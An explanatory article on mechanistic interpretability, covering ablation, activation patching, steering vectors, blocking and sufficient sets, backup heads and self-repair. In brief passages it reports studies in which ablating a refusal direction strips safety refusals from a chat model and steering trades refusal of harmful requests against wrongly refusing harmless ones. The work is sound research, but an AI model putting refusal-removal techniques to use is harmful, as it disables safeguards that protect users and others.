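# What many different successful interventions show about how a neural network represents something

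## The inference and the terms it needs

A researcher found hundreds of vectors, all at right angles to one another, and adding any one of them to a small chat model's internal state makes the model write computer code. This does not by itself show that the model stores "code" in hundreds of places.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers make an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's activations or weights, and see how the output changes. They often find several interventions that have the same effect but are dissimilar, meaning that they share little by some stated measure. Drawing a conclusion about the network from this result requires a premise that researchers usually leave unstated, and some terms are needed to state it.

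### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does a similar calculation with its own weights, which are numbers set during training. Activations are the numbers the layers compute. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per token.

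Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

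$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial list of numbers. Later components receive the sum, and many different sets of contributions can add up to the same sum.

A list of $d$ activations is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0, so those two are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths or on what later layers do with either vector.

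### Ways to read and change a model

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids zeros because they can lie outside the range of a model's natural activations, and performance can then drop for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do.

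Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied in the activations of twelve neurons from its run on a simpler question whose answer is "Simba", and the model answered the riddle with "Simba".

Steering changes an activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation on prompts that show a trait, such as formality, and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this method.

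A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe measures the model without changing it, so it is not an intervention.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest is ablated. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two of the paper's circuits for one grammatical task share 96 of 2,351 connections, an overlap of 4.1%, and both perform the task perfectly.

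Unlearning changes the weights so that the model stops showing a piece of knowledge or an ability. If the model then fails a test for it, the information may be gone or may only be harder to reach.

A set of components is a sufficient set if it produces the behaviour when it alone is active or restored, and a blocking set if ablating it removes the behaviour.

### Present, used, or able to alter the output

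When people discuss how a model represents something, they conflate three questions: where the information is present, which part of it the model uses, and which changes can alter the output.

If a probe, a classifier trained on a layer's activations, can recover a property from them, the information is present there, but later layers may ignore it. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), for example, a classifier uses measurements from many layers to detect whether a model answered from memory or from a supplied text. Leaving out any one layer lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.006, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper interprets this as redundant encoding, but notes that the test concerns the classifier's inputs, not what the model needs.

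*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers have to intervene on the activations that encode the information to show that a model uses it. But an intervention can change the output without changing any information about the question. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. This is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations hardly vary between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The answer depends on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found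 no evidence that the signal contains information about Paris in particular.

### Five structures that could lie behind the result

Suppose a toy model receives requests for code, poems and recipes, and writes code whenever an internal score $s$ reaches 1. At least five arrangements could explain why many interventions on it succeed.

**One localized representation.** A single unit $a$ equals 1 on requests for code and 0 otherwise, and $s = a$. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls the scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. A single direction can play the same role.

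In a **distributed representation**, many components each carry part of the information, and the model must combine them to use it. Suppose unit $a$ is 1 for code and poems, and unit $b$ is 1 for code and recipes. A value of 1 in either unit alone leaves two kinds of request possible, but $s = a + b - 1$ is 1 for code and 0 for poems and recipes. Hinton and colleagues add that each element takes part in representing many different entities, as both units do here.

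**Redundant copies.** Now $a$ and $b$ are each 1 for code only, and $s$ is whichever is larger. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both stops the code. Real models have similar redundancy in backup heads, which are attention heads that stay largely inactive until researchers ablate the heads that normally do the job. Redundancy makes a null result hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the outcome would be the same without one of the causes, even though both played a part.

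**Many routes into one bottleneck.** A downstream bottleneck is a later, low-dimensional stage through which many different upstream changes act on the behaviour. Let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 for code and 0 otherwise, and let the later layers receive only their average, $s = (a+b)/2$. On a request for a poem, two different pushes both produce code:

```
add (2, 0) ──┐
             ├──> s = 1 ──> code
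add (0, 2) ──┘
```

The two vectors are orthogonal, but the later layers receive exactly the same number. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report a likely case of this in chat models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. A single bottleneck probably doesn't fully explain refusal, because removing the direction for safety refusals left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several other kinds of request.

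In **a degenerate solution**, the intervention meets the success test by a route the unmodified model does not use, or by general damage. If the toy model had a unit $d$ that stayed at 0 on every ordinary request but fed into $s$, pushing $d$ to 1 would produce code without showing how the model recognises a request for code. Damage is the more common worry when the aim is to remove a behaviour. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), ablating one direction in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent, and a coherence filter excluded those cases. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) does not test whether general ability survived its interventions, and acknowledges that general degradation remains a possible explanation. Unlike the other four structures, a degenerate solution is a property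 of the intervention and is compatible with any underlying representation.

### What people mean by "distributed"

Researchers call at least three of these structures "distributed". One is a single direction. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a linear representation may be distributed simply because it is rotated relative to the neurons. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) involves two neurons, but it needs only one coordinate if an axis is chosen to lie along it, so the representation is localized in terms of directions.

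"Distributed" also describes the structure in which the model combines partial information, and that use covers two ideas. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of four shapes in four colours, which make sixteen items. A local code needs sixteen neurons. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour needs eight, and it represents independent features separately. A binary code fits the sixteen items into only four neurons, since four on-off units have sixteen states. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) calls the first idea composition and the second superposition, and describes a trade-off between them. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts a 1991 survey in which the philosopher Tim van Gelder had already found that "distributed" could mean using many units per item, pooling many broadly tuned units, or storing several items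 in the same units.

Storing redundant copies of information is different from splitting it across several places. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and finds that ablating related features together does less than their separate effects would suggest. It calls this consistent with distributed representations, in which information lies across many features "but each carries a redundant copy". *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) makes both claims about a language model, concluding that it reads a name redundantly across several layers and that each layer carries part of it. Blocking the relevant connections in one layer lowered the measured behaviour by 41.2 percentage points, which would be surprising if the other layers held complete, working copies.

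In the toy model, a single ablation tells the two structures apart, because losing one part of a distributed representation stops the code and losing one redundant copy does not. With hundreds of small parts, the difference shrinks because losing any one of them hardly matters. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports such a case. Zeroing any single unit of one type left the model's prediction error essentially unchanged, while zeroing the whole block of them raised it by 0.65 nats, a substantial increase. The paper notes that this fits both many copies of one computation and a code spread over many units, and that ablating single units cannot tell them apart. This is an example of non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several explanations equally well.

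### The inference and its missing premise

If a handle is anything a researcher can push to change a behaviour, the tempting argument runs as follows.

1. Several interventions each produce (or remove) the behaviour.
2. The interventions are dissimilar.
3. *Missing premise:* different handles imply different representations.
4. Therefore the model represents the behaviour in several places, or in a distributed way.

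The experiments support the first two steps, at least when the success test is sound. They don't support the third, and the bottleneck example shows that it can be false, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are different ways to change the same number. Venkatesh and Kurapath make a related point about single vectors. Successfully steering a model towards honesty with a vector doesn't show which internal directions the model itself relies on, so calling the vector *the* representation of honesty assumes that no other direction would work.

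There is a second gap, between the two halves of the conclusion. If the missing premise were true, and each of several non-overlapping sets of components held its own working representation, the representation would be redundant. But those sets would count against a strictly distributed representation, in which no small part is sufficient.

Some published work infers a distributed mechanism from dissimilar handles. Chen and colleagues argue from circuits with little overlap to "a more distributed view of computation", in which behaviour comes from competing and partially redundant mechanisms. They also offer a theoretical argument, since low overlap alone would not be enough to establish this view.

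Still, the conclusion is sometimes true. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped examples by how the model appeared to process them and looked for a circuit in each group. In some cases, each circuit worked only on its own variant of the task, as one would expect if the mechanisms were separate. In others, a circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but a circuit for two operands did not work on problems with three. These results are stronger evidence than a count of different successful interventions because they show that the circuits do different things.

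Someone with a set of dissimilar interventions should therefore first separate those that remove the behaviour from those that produce it, since the two kinds support different conclusions. They should then check whether the success test was too easy and whether the search created the variety it found. For steering vectors, the next steps are to calculate how many orthogonal vectors a single direction would allow and to compare the vectors' effects later in the network. Probes, circuits and weight edits each need their own version of these checks. The experiments that distinguish the five structures are worth running only after these checks are done.

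## Sorting interventions into those that remove a behaviour and those that produce it

Suppose one researcher finds five ablations that share no components, each of which stops a model from writing code. Another finds five sets of activations that share no components, and restoring any one of them makes the model write code. Both could report five dissimilar interventions on the same behaviour, but their results support different conclusions. The five ablations are evidence against spare copies, because a spare copy would have kept the behaviour going. The five successful restorations are what we would expect if there were spare copies, but a downstream bottleneck can also produce this result.

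The first step is therefore to sort the interventions into blocking sets, which remove the behaviour, and sufficient sets, which produce it. A blocking set shows that the behaviour needs at least one of the set's members, but not necessarily all of them. In the toy model with two redundant copies, {a, b} is a blocking set, although removing either unit alone leaves the behaviour intact.

### Noising and denoising

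Activation patching can be used to remove a behaviour or to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates both uses with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the behaviour of interest is the answer "Rome", the first prompt is the clean one and the second is the corrupted one. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which patches break the answer "Rome". Denoising copies them the other way and shows which patches bring "Rome" back. So noising tests whether activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other.

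Denoising can show that activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour given the rest of the model, but not that they are sufficient on their own. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the parts of the model that handle English and questions of location work normally in both runs, and patching between the runs cannot detect these parts. The activations that restore "Rome" here would probably not produce it if the researcher ablated the rest of the model.

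Zero and mean ablation belong with noising, and steering towards a behaviour belongs with denoising, although a steering vector can push activations further than any real prompt does. In the bottleneck example, code appears once the average of two units reaches 1. Restoring one unit to its normal value of 1 raises the average to only 0.5, which produces no code, but pushing that unit to 2 raises the average to 1 and produces code. So several restorations that work at normal strength are better evidence for spare copies than several steering vectors that work only at high strength.

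### AND, OR and a serial chain

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that are both on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In an AND gate, the behaviour appears only if both are on. In an OR gate, either is enough. In a serial chain, A switches B on, and B alone feeds the output. The table shows whether the behaviour is present (1) or absent (0) after each patch, with later components recomputing their values as they do in ordinary patching.

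| Experiment | AND | OR | Chain (A → B → output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising either input of the AND gate blocks its output, so {A} and {B} are each blocking sets, but only the pair is sufficient to produce the output. Either input of the OR gate is sufficient on its own, so blocking the output requires noising both. A researcher who only noised one component at a time would therefore find both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate.

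In the chain, all four single patches succeed, although there is only one route to the output. Restoring A works because B is then recomputed from A, so the two "alternative" sufficient sets are two stages of the same mechanism. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by restoring A while holding B at its corrupted value, since the behaviour then returns in the OR gate but not in the chain. Path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen later component, can make the same distinction in larger networks.

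Real circuits can mix these structures. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the initial activations for both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its activation already combines both words, whereas restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing.

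Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used noising and denoising to classify connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER, meaning that the inputs sum, if both did. They then removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. The inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of spare copies, while AND gates usually combined different functions. The labels depend on comparing circuits of similar size, because if noising finds far more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections are labelled AND.

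### How the threshold changes the count

When a researcher scores a behaviour only as present or absent, inputs that add together can behave like an AND gate, an OR gate or something in between. Suppose a clean prompt turns on $N$ units that contribute equally, and the behaviour appears when at least $T$ of them are on.

To remove the behaviour, the researcher must leave at most $T-1$ units on, which means ablating $N-T+1$ of them. The number of non-overlapping sets of that size that fit into $N$ units is

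$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{N-T+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. To produce the behaviour when all the units are off, the researcher must switch on $T$ of them, and $\lfloor N/T \rfloor$ non-overlapping sets of that size fit. With ten units, this gives:

| Threshold $T$ | Units to ablate | Disjoint blocking sets | Units to activate | Disjoint sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
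| 1 (OR) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 (AND) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The ten units have the same activations in every row. Only the threshold differs, and it belongs to the later stage that reads the units. A researcher can find two ablations with no units in common when $T=6$, and three activations with no units in common when $T=3$. Neither count is evidence about how the units encode the behaviour.

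If the researcher accepts partly overlapping sets, the counts are much higher. With $T=6$, any five of the ten units form a blocking set, which gives 252 blocking sets of that size. A search that starts from different random points could return a different set almost every time.

The effective threshold also changes with the prompt and the success test. When the score barely clears the threshold, a smaller change can reverse the outcome. This may be why Yavuz found disjoint sets of neurons that each flipped an answer more often when the model was less confident.

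Restoring the members of a blocking set one at a time shows whether each could produce the behaviour alone. If they are full spare copies, restoring any one should bring the behaviour back. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 54 "lesions", most of them groups of several attention heads. With the lesion in place, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the most helpful single head tested raised this to 5.5, and restoring all the heads raised it to 8, close to the 8.5 of the intact models. The heads therefore mostly seem to contribute shares that add up.

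### Why every sufficient set overlaps every blocking set

In the threshold example, the sizes of a smallest blocking set and a smallest sufficient set add up to $N+1$. Since there are only $N$ units, the two sets must share at least one. Two such sets also overlap in any monotone system, meaning one in which activating more components never removes the behaviour.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be a sufficient set and $B$ a blocking set, and suppose that they share no member.

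1. Ablate everything outside $S$. The behaviour is present, because $S$ is sufficient.
2. Switch back on every other component that is not in $B$. The behaviour is still present, because the system is monotone.
3. Now everything is on except $B$. The behaviour must be absent, because $B$ is a blocking set.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so $S$ and $B$ must share a member.

This lets us use a list of interventions to constrain the mechanism. If five disjoint ablations each remove the behaviour, every sufficient set contains at least five components, one from each ablation. If a single head is a blocking set, every sufficient set contains that head, so no two sufficient sets are disjoint. A model can have $m$ disjoint blocking sets and $k$ disjoint sufficient sets, but only if it has at least $m \times k$ components, because each pair of a blocking set and a sufficient set must share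 a component that no other pair shares. For example, suppose that a behaviour needs two stages, and that either A1 or A2 can perform the first and either B1 or B2 can perform the second. Then {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} both block the behaviour, while {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} both produce it.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a stronger result for monotone tests. The smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a smallest sufficient set, and the same holds with "blocking" and "sufficient" swapped. They checked small image classifiers for blocking sets of up to three components, and none of the circuits they found was smaller than this result allows. Engineers use the same relation in fault-tree analysis. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes how a minimal cut set makes a system fail and a minimal path set keeps it working.

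If a researcher finds a sufficient set and a blocking set with no member in common, one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. One possibility is that the system is not monotone, because some components cancel others. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six units combined by exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first unit alone gives the right output for every input. The second and third units are identical, so they cancel. Ablating only the second leaves the third uncancelled and makes the output wrong. The first unit is therefore a sufficient set, and the second is a blocking set.

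The chain in the table also violates the rule, since restoring A produces the behaviour and noising B removes it. This happens because restoring A also restores B, so A was never active alone. In other cases, the tests for removal and production differ. Suppose each half of a model, acting alone, produces the behaviour on 40% of prompts. If "removed" means below 50% and "produced" means above 20%, ablating one half counts as removal and activating only the other half counts as production. A violation is therefore a reason to look for cancellation, for one set feeding the other, or for a mismatch in prompts, replacement values or success tests.

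### Backup heads in the IOI task

Except in the chain, these derivations treat components as independent switches. In a transformer, ablating one component changes the input to later ones, which often partly compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out which of two named people receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and three name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The paper measures performance by the logit (the raw score a model gives a possible next token)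 of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 over many such sentences.

Ablating all the name movers at once reduced this difference by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the name, and the paper calls the eight strongest of them backup name movers. Four of these already closely resembled ordinary name movers before the ablation. The other four behaved differently, including two that copied both names equally.

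Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test to catch missing backups. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and joins them with an OR gate. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so a researcher could easily find one and miss the other. Ablating the circuit they found would then disable everything in the proposed explanation, but the full model would still work. The test therefore makes the same ablations in the proposed circuit and in the full model and compares the results. For the IOI circuit, ablating random heads or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the two, but a targeted search found ablations that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit is incomplete even with the eight backup heads included.

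### How much of the loss the model makes up

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated the model's layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less.

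The paper uses a toy model to show why an ablation might have no effect at all. Let the output be

$$y = x + f$$

where $x$ is the component under study, which normally equals some input $u$, and $f$ is the response of a later component. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ works normally and $u$ when the researcher sets $x$ to 0, the output is $u$ in both cases. This is perfect self-repair. If instead $f = -x$, the output is 0 in both cases, because the later component always erases what $x$ writes. The ablation has no effect either way, but only the first model has a backup.

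Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated, using ordinary text and several model families. They compared the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this repair in many later layers, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

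Part of this repair requires no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the ablation changes the head's direct effect by $\Delta DE$, then, with all other components held fixed,

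$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head also changes the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the head's contribution, or 38%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

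### Whether the repair comes from spare copies

Self-repair can occur without redundancy, because the later component may have been opposing the ablated one before the ablation. If one component adds 1 to a logit and another responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even if the second component could not replace the first.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is how self-repair generally works. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just ablating these neurons, they varied the strength of their true-or-false signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each of 81 later components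 contributed to the correct answer. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

with a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the component works against the signal. Suppose that "own" is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.7. The component contributes −0.5 in the normal model and +0.2 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compares only those two points will think that a backup has stepped in, when the component's rule has not changed.

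The evidence is strongest for this task, in which the model answers in a single token. The components were also chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical. On the IOI task, however, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

Some of these heads may still be real spare copies. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in other kinds of text without any ablation. The heads also start copying names on the IOI task when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. A head may be able to do the job but be held back in proportion to how well another head is doing it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, a small open model, the contribution of backup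 heads rose and the heads that suppress copying lost nearly all their effect. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those heads probably depend on a less direct signal.

If the network offsets the effect of an ablation, that is therefore weak evidence that it contains a second copy. Showing that the supposed backup can produce the behaviour without the original component is better evidence.

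### How single ablations mislead

Most ablation studies treat a component as a cause if the behaviour would have been absent without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that this test systematically misses the causes of overdetermined effects, which have several causes that are each sufficient, such as the output of an OR gate with both inputs on. Backup heads are an example of preemption, in which one cause acts and its replacement stays inactive unless the first fails. In either case, ablating one cause leaves the behaviour unchanged. Checking which causes are active in the unmodified model can distinguish the two cases, since both causes are active under overdetermination and only one is under preemption.

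Any list of successful single ablations is biased towards components that have no backup, because ablating the others did nothing. If ablating any one of several components removes the behaviour, that is good evidence that those components have no full substitutes, but not that the rest of the mechanism lacks redundancy.

Mueller's second warning is that showing that A affects B and that B affects the output does not show that A affects the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. The inference held in the serial chain above, where B was the only route, but Mueller expects such bottlenecks to be uncommon among single neurons and heads.

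Partial self-repair is most misleading when the success test is pass or fail. Suppose a behaviour appears when a score is at least 2, the normal score is 4, and one head contributes 3. Without self-repair, ablating the head would lower the score to 1 and remove the behaviour. If the model makes up 70% of the loss, the score is 3.1 and the behaviour stays. The head then looks irrelevant on the pass-or-fail test, even though the drop from 4 to 3.1 is easy to see in the score itself. Because such drops remain visible, Heimersheim and Nanda expect that researchers can usually detect important components despite self-repair.

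When a single ablation has no effect, the next step is to ablate components together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that redundant pathways can make each of several connections dispensable on its own, so a search can keep different ones each time. The result of a joint ablation can also change as a model trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two attention heads that help Pythia-14M, a very small model, handle words with several meanings. Early in training, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

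## Checking that success was not too easy or created by the search

Suppose a researcher ablates 2,000 groups of twelve neurons and finds 40 that change a model's answer. If random groups of that size change the answer 2% of the time, chance alone would produce about 40 successes. Even if the 40 groups have no neurons in common, they only show that the answer was easy to change.

If researchers use an optimiser to design each intervention, it can, with enough freedom, build a route to the behaviour that the unmodified network does not use. A second run can build a different route. Researchers therefore need to check that the test was not too easy and the search was not too flexible before they count their successes as evidence about the network.

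### A group of neurons that passed the usual checks

The twelve neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment passed the usual comparison with random neurons, although they seem to supply only a nearly constant signal. Zeroing them lowered the margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong option's) by 27%.

The group also passed several other tests, but these do not confirm a real mechanism, because a constant signal that supports whichever answer is right would pass them too. The effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Subsets that worked well on one phrasing of a question also worked well on others, and the whole group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Consistent with such a signal, the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

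The number of successful subsets depended on the success criterion. Yavuz first planned to require a subset to remove half of the margin, but in a pilot none of the 4,096 subsets did. Yavuz then lowered the threshold to half of the full group's effect, or roughly 13% of the margin. Under this threshold, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal successful subsets, which stop working if they lose any neuron. Eight of the ten questions had at least two such subsets with no neuron in common, though none of these interventions comes close to changing the model's answer.

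### Disjoint subsets that change an answer

Yavuz's second experiment, which included the Lion King riddle, used a stricter criterion. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind and, for each of three models, kept the ten or eleven it answered reliably. For each question, Yavuz patched in the values of twelve selected neurons from a question about the first step alone. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the right one.

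| Model | Twelve selected neurons change the answer | Twelve random neurons change it | Disjoint subsets each change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 0 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The last column covers only the questions on which the full group succeeded. On these questions, the smallest successful subset had between one and eight neurons, so the full group was never necessary.

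Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 on which the model was more confident. The threshold effect described earlier would produce this pattern. If each of the twelve neurons lowers the margin by 0.6, overcoming a margin of 2 takes four neurons, and the twelve can be split into three such groups. Overcoming a margin of 4 takes seven, and twelve neurons can't contain two separate groups of that size. The neurons' effects were roughly additive in Yavuz's data, so differences in confidence could explain much of the variation without any difference in how the model represents the answer.

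These neurons were more specific to their question than the ones in the first experiment. Copying in their values from the matching first step typically lowered the margin by 152% to 189%, depending on the model. A drop of more than 100% changes the answer. The same neurons typically lowered the margin of other questions by only 9% to 18%. But giving them values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered their own question's margin by 85% to 92%. So about half of the effect came from disrupting the right answer and didn't depend on any information about Simba.

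The results come from small models and few questions. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the data from one model, and the questions with large margins may differ from the rest in other ways. Yavuz also judged the disjoint subsets only by comparing the scores of two answers, without checking what the model would write. In the one case where Yavuz did check the text, four different four-neuron subsets each made Qwen3-1.7B write "Simba", but they were not disjoint because all four contained the same two neurons.

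The random control is also limited, because Yavuz drew only one random group per question. If we treat the 32 draws as independent, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Even at a 1% rate, a search through 1,000 random groups would find about ten successes.

### How a patch can create its own route

An optimised intervention can mislead even when random ones never succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens in subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation from one run into another. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces the activation $a$ with

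$$a' = a + \left(v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a\right)v$$

where $a_{\text{source}}$ is the activation from the other run. The patched activation matches the source along $v$ and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to $v$.

Consider a layer with two units, whose activation is $(x, y)$. The unit $x$ is −1 on one kind of prompt and 1 on the other, but it has no effect on later layers. The unit $y$ is 0 on every prompt, but changing it would affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues call a unit like $x$ causally disconnected and one like $y$ dormant. Suppose the layer contributes $y$ to the output. This contribution is always 0 on normal prompts, so the layer does not help the network tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

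Now suppose we patch from a source activation of (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the original activation's value is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference is $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this by $v$ gives (1, 1), and adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
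| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Only $x$ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only $y$ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal patch takes a real difference between the prompts that doesn't affect later layers and moves part of it into a unit that does. Patching either unit alone would not have this effect. Optimising for a larger output will therefore favour the diagonal direction, even though copying all of the layer's activations would not change the output.

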